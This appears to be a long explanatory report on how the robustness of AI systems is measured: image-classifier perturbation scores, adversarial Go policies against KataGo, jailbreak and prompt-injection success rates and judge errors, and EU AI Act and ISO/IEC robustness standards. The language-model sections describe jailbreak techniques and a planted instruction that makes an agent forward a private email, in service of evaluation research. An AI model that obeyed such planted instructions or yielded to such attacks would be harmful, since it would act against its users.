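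The conflict arises only if the true class changes somewhere within ε. Suppose an image has a single feature with value 1, and the true class changes when the feature drops below 0. With ε = 0.8, a model can give the same answer for every allowed change and always be right. With ε = 1.5, a model that always gives the same answer is wrong when the feature is between −0.5 and 0, yet it counts as a success under the usual definition of robust accuracy.

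For real pictures, nobody knows exactly where the true class changes. The distance between the closest two images of different classes in a dataset is only an upper limit on the smallest change that alters the true class, since an altered image doesn't have to be in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues' result is therefore not much of an argument against robustness to invisible changes, but it means that a higher score at a large ε can reflect a worse model.

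### How the combining rule picks the winner

A tester who wants one number to cover several kinds of change must choose how to combine the separate measurements. In this invented example, the last column gives the best accuracy that a specially trained network reaches for each kind of change.

| Change or score | Model A | Model B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 72% | 40% | 80% |
| Blur | 48% | 42% | 60% |
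| Warping | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Average | 42.7% | 38.0% | |
| Worst kind | 8% | 32% | |
| Average share of specialist's accuracy | 63.3% | 66.7% | |

A has the higher plain average, but B leads on the other two scores. B's normalised score is higher because warping is hard for every network, so its 32% counts as 80% of what is achievable. If someone trained a better specialist that reached 64% under warping, A's normalised score would fall to 60.8% and B's to 56.7%, putting A ahead although neither model had changed. UAR and the competitiveness ratio both have this weakness, which is why their designers fix the reference networks.

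The average also depends on which tests are included. Adding a second kind of noise, on which the models score the same as on the first, would increase A's lead from under 5 points to 11.5. An average makes sense when the tester knows roughly how often each change will occur, as with weather. It makes less sense for attacks, because an attacker will use whichever change works.

"Worst case" also has two meanings. MultiRobustBench uses the lowest score that any one attack setting produces on the whole test set. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose the most harmful kind of change for each picture, which is stricter. Model B's accuracy by that rule could be anywhere from 0% to 32%, depending on how often the three attacks succeed on the same pictures.

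### What counts as a failure in other tasks

All these scores at least count the same thing, a picture with the wrong label. Other tasks have different failures and different units.

| Task | Output | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One class | Share of wrong answers |
| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | Overlap between predicted and true regions |
| Regression, such as predicting a car's path | Numbers | Distance from the true values, such as metres |
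| Speech recognition | Text | Word errors per word spoken |
| Game playing | Moves | Share of games won against a given opponent |

In segmentation, an answer can be partly right. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture, and the model marks 100 pixels, of which 80 are correct. The overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area, is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%, but 99.6% of the picture's pixels are labelled correctly. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which measure the tester uses and what score the tester requires. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) examines whether robustness carries over between kinds of change in segmentation by training a separate model on each kind of adversarial example and testing every model on all kinds.

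Speech errors can be equally hard to compare. If a person says "turn the lights off", the transcripts "turn lights off" and "turn the lights on" both have one error in four words, but only the second makes a device do the opposite.

Dividing the score under attack by the clean score removes the unit, but it doesn't make the results comparable. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for models that predict where road users will move, lets an attacker shift the observed paths by up to one metre. The prediction error of one model, ADAPT, rose by about 34%, while the errors of two others grew more than six- to sevenfold. Such ratios favour models that start out inaccurate. If one model's error rises from 2 metres to 2.4 and another's from 0.5 metres to 1.5, the first error has grown by only 20% and the second has tripled, but the second model is still more accurate.

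### Go programs and the worst opponent

Players of the board game Go measure strength by results against many opponents, which is an average-case score. By that measure, the open-source program KataGo is far stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a program that learns only to beat one particular opponent, in this case KataGo. The policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general.

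The adversary's most effective method was to let KataGo form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat to the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

This test has no ε, because the attacker controls only its own moves and may play any legal one. Human players easily see the danger to the ring, so the result can't come from positions that nobody could judge correctly.

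In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which won with variations of the same ring. As with image classifiers, a defence's success against known attacks was little evidence that it would stop new ones. A developer who measured only KataGo's playing strength could not have predicted either result.

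### One metric or twenty-three

In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) argues for a single metric across five kinds of test data: clean images, corrupted images, adversarial examples, images of objects from classes the network never learned, and images that show no object. The network should give the correct class for the first three kinds and reject the other two.

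Spratling points out that existing measures of rejection check only whether the network accepts and rejects the right images. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures from ten known classes and 1,000 of unknown objects. A network that rejects exactly the unknown ones and labels the rest at random gets a perfect rejection score. Its share of correct responses is (1,000 + 100) ÷ 2,000, or 55%.

Spratling also criticises testers who set a new rejection threshold for each set of unknown images, since a deployed network has to use one threshold for everything. A strict threshold rejects more unknown objects, but it may also reject foggy pictures of known ones. On his benchmark, even networks trained with leading robustness methods made mistakes on some kinds of data.

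A shared definition of a right response lets testers score all five kinds of data in the same unit, but only for classifiers. The tester still has to choose how much of each kind to include, which affects the score. With 100 unknown pictures instead of 1,000, the network that guesses at random scores 18% instead of 55%.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach and reports 23 metrics. Some describe properties of the model, such as its accuracy under attack, its confidence in wrong answers and the distance to its class boundaries. Others describe the test. For example, one divides each neuron's usual output range into 100 sections and reports the share that the test images reach, which shows how much of the network's behaviour the test has exercised.

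The longer list can reveal weaknesses that a single number can miss. Guo and colleagues found that some defences with high accuracy under attack did badly on stricter metrics. But the framework doesn't include a rule for choosing between two models when each is better on some of the metrics.

Some metrics also share a name but are calculated differently. Two are called "adversarial accuracy", but one counts the attacked images that the model gets wrong and the other counts those it gets right. The framework's mean corruption error isn't divided by AlexNet's errors, so it isn't comparable with the ImageNet-C score of the same name.

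## Measuring the robustness of language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Researchers usually report resistance to either as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack works.

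The tests for image classifiers don't carry over to language models, for several reasons:

- Text has no agreed distance. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may keep it. A limit on distance would also exclude realistic attacks, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input looked like.
- Harm has no exact label. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but people can disagree on whether a vague or partly wrong answer to a dangerous question is harmful.
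- Attackers can try many times. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

A tester therefore has to choose a set of requests, a number of attempts, a judge that decides which answers count as successes, and a way to turn the judge's verdicts into a rate. A common choice is

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer ÷ all requests

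Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 10 requests, and one of the 1,000 answers is harmful. If the attack success rate is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, it is 10%, although only 0.1% of the answers were harmful.

### The requests

A test set can contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 published requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" In the original study, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded on the first attempt without a jailbreak, depending on the model.

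Ten of the requests concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered only the two acceptable requests would have a 20% attack success rate in this category without breaking the policy.

Test sets can also mix different kinds of harm. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A model without that training gets a worse overall score even if it resists every attempt to make it explain how to build a weapon.

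### The number of attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.5%, an attacker who makes K = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of succeeding at least once. An unskilled attacker can do this with patience or a short program.

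The formula applies to a single request. A test set usually contains both easy and hard requests, so two sets with the same average success rate on the first attempt can have very different rates after more attempts. The table compares a set in which every request has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt with one in which a tenth of the requests have a 5% chance and the rest have none.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 0.5% | A tenth at 5%, the rest at 0% |
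|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the results of large tests from small ones. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its parameter α, which is small when many requests have a chance close to zero, from n attempts on every request. The predicted rate after N attempts is

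rate(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − rate(n)) · (n ÷ N)^α

If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 76% with α = 0.4 but only 52% with α = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the formula's prediction always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it would eventually be too high for a test set like the second one in the table, where most requests can never succeed.

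The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack using fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both got up to five answers per request, the fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

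Published comparisons don't always account for how many answers each attack gets per request. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

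They therefore recommend comparing every attack with simply repeating the request. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 policy requests from Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, with a setting that made its word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from repeated attempts.

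Repeating a request can matter at ordinary settings too. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, their strictest judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The study covers only small, older models, and newer ones may refuse more consistently. But a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

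### The judge

The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any answer without them as a successful attack. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, because having people read thousands of answers would take too long and cost too much.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models and scored the results with three judges: a keyword search, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3 with detailed scoring instructions. The table gives the average success rates of four of the attacks, in percent.

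| Type of attack | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Automated refinement | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation ranked as the best of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the worst under Qwen3. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers to translated requests only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. Which judge was stricter also depended on the attack. The trained classifier counted none of the fictional scenarios as successes, while Qwen3 counted 37.3%.

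Researchers check the accuracy of judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on 400 human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers and wrongly marked 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, agreed on 88.3%.

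The labelled answers came from the same research that introduced JADES, which may have given JADES an advantage. But JADES also came first on a second set of 330 answers from a different source, agreeing with people on 95.2% of them. For comparison, a judge that labelled every answer "failed" would have agreed with people on 78%, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, based on 6,642 human labels, that four judges did little better than chance on average on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

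The two results are compatible, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are obvious refusals. Two judges recognise the refusals and flag the other 100 answers, but only 50 of those are harmful. Each judge is right on 95% of all answers but only 50% of the flagged ones, and counts 100 harmful answers instead of 50. A judge can therefore agree with people on most answers and still give a success rate that is double the true one.

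How human labelers define harm also matters. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that checks for useful information would disagree with those labels even when it correctly applied its own definition.

### How judge errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors when each request gets one answer:

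measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The judge's hit rate is the share of successful attempts that it recognises, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. In one example, two models have the same true success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured rates differ by 14 points because the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate differ between the models.

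| Model | True rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Judges sometimes make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

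False alarms matter most for robust models. If the true attack success rate is 1%, the measured rate would be 6.6% with a judge that has a 90% hit rate and JADES's false-alarm rate of 5.8%, and most of those measured successes would be false alarms. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. A model that never gives a harmful answer could therefore have a measured attack success rate of 63% when each attack is allowed 100 attempts.

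In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Using more judges has limited benefit, because nearly all the judges were wrong on some requests.

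### Plain requests as a fast proxy

A strong test of a language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also looked for proxies for language models. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 open models that they class as below 10 billion parameters. Some were different versions of the same model, including versions with extra training against attacks.

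The reference test combined six published attacks, which together produced 727 candidate inputs for each of 300 harmful requests, or more than 7 million attempts across all the models. Each model answered each candidate once, without randomness. An attempt succeeded if two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, both flagged the answer as harmful. A request counted as a failure of the model if any of its candidates succeeded.

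The results were compared with those of three tests that take little compute. The first sends the plain request and checks the answer. The second also supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The third alters the numbers that represent the request inside the model. This requires full access to the model, so the third test isn't a realistic attack on an online service.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, testing one model on 300 requests takes about six days. The first two fast tests took about a second per request and the third about five, so each would take about 5 to 25 minutes for 300 requests.

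Of the three tests, plain requests best predicted how the full set of attacks ranked the models. Across model families, their success rate had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the full set, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Kendall's τ for plain requests was 0.83, so they put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the full set did. Plain requests also worked well for ranking versions of Llama 3 8B and for tracking how its robustness changed as Beyer and colleagues trained it against attacks.

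Plain requests and the full set of attacks had very different success rates. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the full set of attacks succeeded on nearly every request. The two rates can still give the same ranking if models that answer harmful requests more readily are also easier to break, as in this invented example.

| Model | Plain requests | Full set of attacks |
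|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 15% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 3% | 90% |

Both tests rank the models A, B, C, so the rank correlation is perfect. But a developer who sees only the 0.3% could not tell that attackers can break model A on 15% of requests. In the real data, the relationship between the two rates was too curved for a straight line to convert one into the other.

Small rates are also hard to measure. Model B, with a true rate of 1%, has a 61% chance of showing no failure on 50 requests and would then look like a model that never fails. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. This is why plain requests ranked models less accurately than the third fast test when Beyer and colleagues used fewer than 50 requests. They expect that more robust models will need larger test sets. If plain requests succeed 0.01% of the time, for example, a tester would need about 10,000 of them to see one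 failure on average.

The two tests may also be less closely related than the correlation suggests, because the plain requests and the attacks covered the same harmful topics and the same judges scored both. If the judges tend to misread one model's style as harmful, that model looks weak in both tests. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that a score can separate the best models from one another.

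Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger models or other attacks. They also ran the models without the filters that companies add to their products, and the attacks didn't include long conversations led by skilled people. If developers began to choose models by this proxy, they could train a model to refuse the plain requests without making it harder to jailbreak, which would probably weaken the correlation. For now, the proxy is useful for choosing which versions of a small model to test fully, but it cannot replace the full test.

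### Why tests of language models are harder to trust

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made research on attacks and defences harder at every stage, and its results harder to assess. They point out that researchers have struggled for a decade even with small changes to images, where everyone agrees on the limits and on what counts as a mistake.

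Robustness is harder to define for language models because there is no agreed limit on attacks and no formal definition of harm. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new, so many people would not call this a jailbreak.

Inputs that make a model fail are harder to search for in text than in images. There is nothing halfway between two words, so gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels. Automated attacks on language models are therefore weak, and human experts still find failures that programs miss. Testers have no equivalent of AutoAttack for these models. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

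Schwinn and colleagues add that testers can no longer check for a faulty test by removing the limit on the size of the change and seeing whether the attack still fails. Attacks on language models have no such limit, and automated ones still often fail. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

Evaluating language models is harder because it depends on judges, and a defence can benefit from the judge's mistakes. If a developer filters a model's answers with a program much like the judge, the filter blocks the answers that the judge would flag. The measured attack success rate falls almost to zero, but harmful answers that both programs miss still get through. The attack success rate is also zero for a model that refuses everything, so the tester has to check that the model helps with ordinary requests. No single test set covers everything people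 use a chatbot for.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the field has stopped studying toy problems and started on real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, while an image classifier has to judge when "cat" is the right answer. They respond that an attacker can break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, so a rule about what a model should never explain is hard to define and to test.

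The most important objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. Both can be true. If the chance of success per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, casual users will see far fewer harmful answers, but someone who tries a request 1,000 times will still almost certainly succeed.

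### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn and colleagues made a similar diagnosis in 2025 and proposed that some research use narrower problems with clear answers. For example, a tester could check only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Testing each harm separately would also show whether a low score comes from dangerous advice or copied song lyrics.

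They also suggest training a model to keep a secret key unless the user enters a particular input. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, so a simple text comparison can replace the judge. The tester also knows that at least one successful input exists, so if an attack fails to get the key, the attack is at fault.

For the rest of the test, they call for open models, shared software and public leaderboards, similar to what RobustBench provides for image classifiers. They also want companies to keep a fixed version of a proprietary model available for a guaranteed period when researchers need to study it.

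The main objection to a hidden-key test, which the paper proposing it also discusses, is that a model can do well on a narrow test and still fail in use. A model that keeps the key secret may still give dangerous advice, just as an image classifier that resists small pixel changes may fail on images taken in fog. People have also found serious weaknesses in language models by rewording requests in ways that no narrow test would have included. A hidden-key test is therefore better for comparing attack methods than for deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release.

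### Comparing system cards and government tests

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Government institutes also test some models. Success rates from both sources, like those in research papers, depend on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge.

Jailbreak success rates can't be compared directly when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Suppose one system card gives a success rate of 2% with one attempt per request, and another gives 20% within 100 attempts. If all requests are equally hard for the first model, its rate would reach 87% after 100 attempts, making the second model much more robust. But if the first model always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the others, its rate would stay at 2%, making it the more robust model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting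 the success rate at several numbers of attempts, which would distinguish these cases and give language models something like the robustness curve of an image classifier.

Two tests may also cover different parts of a product. A company can add filters that check requests and answers, and watch for accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. An institute that tests the model without these protections should expect a higher attack success rate than an outsider who tests the finished product, which is what an ordinary attacker would face. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell whether an improvement comes from the model or from a new filter. Companies also update their models without announcement, so a rate may no longer hold a few months later.

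Prompt injection is easier to score in one respect, because the tester can check what the model did. If the planted instruction was to forward a private email, the tester can check whether the model forwarded it, and no judge has to assess the wording of an answer. But the tester has to build a realistic environment with mailboxes, files and websites, and the result depends on which tasks and tools that environment includes. Rando and colleagues point out that such environments take substantial resources to extend and that many studies use simpler simulations with a language model as the judge.

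The score also depends on how capable the model is. A model that can't operate the email program will never forward the private email, so it may look more resistant than a more capable model that sometimes obeys the attacker. A report of a prompt-injection rate therefore has to include the share of ordinary tasks the model completes in the same environment.

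## What standards and laws ask for in place of a single test

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be robust but doesn't define a robustness score or a pass mark. Standards bodies, companies and assessors have to decide what to test and what result is good enough.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rule on robustness, which has five paragraphs:

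1. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities, which look after measurement standards.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used for it.
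4. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans can help to achieve this.
5. The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples.

Article 15 contains no norm or perturbation size. Its duty to declare metrics covers accuracy, which has a standard test, but not robustness. (Article 13 separately requires the instructions to give the level of robustness at which the provider, the company responsible for the system, tested it. It doesn't name a metric either.)

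Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Results on a corruption test set would therefore mainly support a claim about paragraph 4, while AutoAttack results would mainly support one about paragraph 5.

A system may still comply even if it contains a fragile network. If a classifier fails on blurred scans, the provider can add a check that detects blurred scans and sends them to a doctor. The provider then needs to measure how often the check misses a blurred scan, which is separate from the classifier's accuracy on such scans.

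A general duty has an advantage over a fixed number, since an ε of 8/255 doesn't apply to a system that reads job applications. But a provider can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether its tests are sufficient.

An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers more time but left their duties unchanged. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers name late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

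### The missing European standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirement it covers. A harmonised standard for robustness could spell out what "appropriate" means as a list of steps, but none exists yet.

Standards bodies first planned a combined document on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, but the committee has apparently split it. The comment period on a draft of the combined document closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). In the German standards body's project list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for robustness is now a separate Part 5, and accuracy is Part 4. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and Part 5 has no published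 draft. The entry for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract describes transparency.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the first harmonised standard under the Act covers a company's quality management. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May. Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, so rules for testing against them could end up in that document rather than in the one on robustness.

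The robustness standard may come too late for the first deadline, which is 16 months after the separate project began. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission has proposed changes to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. A standard finished four years after August 2026 would still arrive two years after the last high-risk duties begin, although the earlier work on the combined draft should shorten the process. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" as a back-up for unfinished standards.

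In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Three kinds of method in ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. It gives assessors a procedure and a vocabulary but no universal score. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview that divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups.

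| Method | What the assessor does | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on chosen data | How many defective units does the system produce? |
| Formal | Proves a property for a whole set of inputs | Does the system always stay within its safety limits? |
| Empirical | Runs trials and uses expert judgement | Is the behaviour in this trial satisfactory? |

Statistical results are reproducible if the data stay the same, but empirical results may not be, because they include subjective assessments. Part 1 recommends combining methods because each only partly indicates robustness.

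The procedure has six steps: state the goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system has met the goals. "Robust to unfamiliar inputs" is too vague to be a goal, because a network may handle unfamiliar inputs from its own field but fail on inputs from another.

If the system fails, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may add or modify metrics. This makes sense when the first metric was unsuitable, but it also lets a developer look for a metric that the system passes.

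### What the assessor has to specify

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal verification. An assessor who wants to prove that a network's answer stays the same has to define the set of inputs, the possible outputs and the property to be proved. For a face detector, the set of inputs might include only faces that are at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible.

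Most such properties are local, meaning they cover variations of one particular input. For a photograph of a car, the assessor may require the network to answer "car" for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this property covers only that photograph. Properties that hold for all valid inputs are easier to state when each input variable has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when it is a single pixel.

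Part 2 also includes relevance, which concerns how strongly each input affects the answer. For instance, an assessor might check that a network recognises vehicles by their wheels rather than by the background. Experts can disagree about whether the result is acceptable, so Part 2 recommends agreeing in advance on how to resolve such conflicts, and suggests a vote.

Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO/IEC members finished voting on it in April 2026. The draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), requires the assessor to describe the system's intended domain, the changes it should withstand, and whether those changes fall inside or outside the domain. For example, if a speech recogniser is built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside the domain and Austrian German falls outside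 it.

A different mix of ordinary inputs also counts as a change. Suppose the recogniser gets 86% of men's sentences and 94% of women's right. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90%. If 80% of the speakers are men, accuracy falls to 87.6%, although no recording has become harder to understand.

The draft attaches a pass rule to some measurements but not to others.

| Measurement | The system passes if |
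|---|---|
| Drop in performance from normal to changed data | The drop is below the threshold |
| Share of test cases that fail | The share is below the threshold |
| Estimated probability of failure | The probability is below a critical value |
| Scores based on Lipschitz constants or curvature | No pass rule: for comparing models only |

The assessor has to test each change separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations of changes. Testing combinations makes sense because a network can withstand two kinds of change on their own but fail when an attacker combines them.

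### What the standards leave to judgement

The draft of Part 3 leaves threshold values to the organisation. The organisation has to choose each one before the test, based on the task, the context and existing good practice, and justify the choice in writing. If it sets no threshold when it first plans the system, it has to set one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. A developer can therefore measure the model first and then choose a threshold the model is likely to meet.

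The choice of test data also depends on judgement. According to ISO/IEC's Part 1, there is no general method for deciding whether a dataset is relevant, and the evaluation can change with the dataset.

The draft covers the measurement of adversarial robustness in only two sentences. It defines the measure as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and names FGSM and PGD among the possible attacks. It doesn't set a number of attack steps or require an adaptive attack. If a network masks its gradients, two assessors could both follow the draft, one using FGSM and the other PGD, and reach opposite conclusions.

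The draft also suggests using the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident, and treats lower entropy as a sign of greater robustness. But entropy depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by a large constant would make a network look more robust without changing any of its decisions.

The draft's advice to use Lipschitz-based scores only for comparing models is more cautious, though perhaps still not cautious enough. CLEVER, which uses the same approach, ranked several networks differently than a strong attack did.

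### Spain's guide for providers

The European standard is not yet available, but Spain's AI supervision agency has published a non-binding guide to the robustness requirement. The guide (AESIA, 2025) lets providers choose their own metrics and thresholds and shows how to do so in two hypothetical cases.

In the first, a system sorts reports into true and false ones. The main danger is that it labels a true report false, so that nobody acts on it. The provider tests whether small changes in wording alter the answer:

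1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports.
2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
3. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the system's answers on the new and original reports.

In a 200-word report, this test changes ten words at random. It is fast and easy to repeat, but it measures average robustness, and someone who chose the ten words deliberately could do much more damage. Some random changes may also alter the report's meaning, in which case the answer should change. The example doesn't set a pass mark.

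The second case is a system that helps decide which employees to promote. The provider can't find a suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It sets thresholds for four properties, including stability and relevance, then repeatedly tests and improves the system until it meets them.

Repeated testing can produce a pass by luck. If an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the provider runs ten independent tests without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Running a final test only once, on fresh data, would avoid this.

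Under the guide, the provider must also give users ways to monitor the system, and the system must be able to stop in a controlled way if its robustness is no longer adequate.

### One medical classifier, two verdicts

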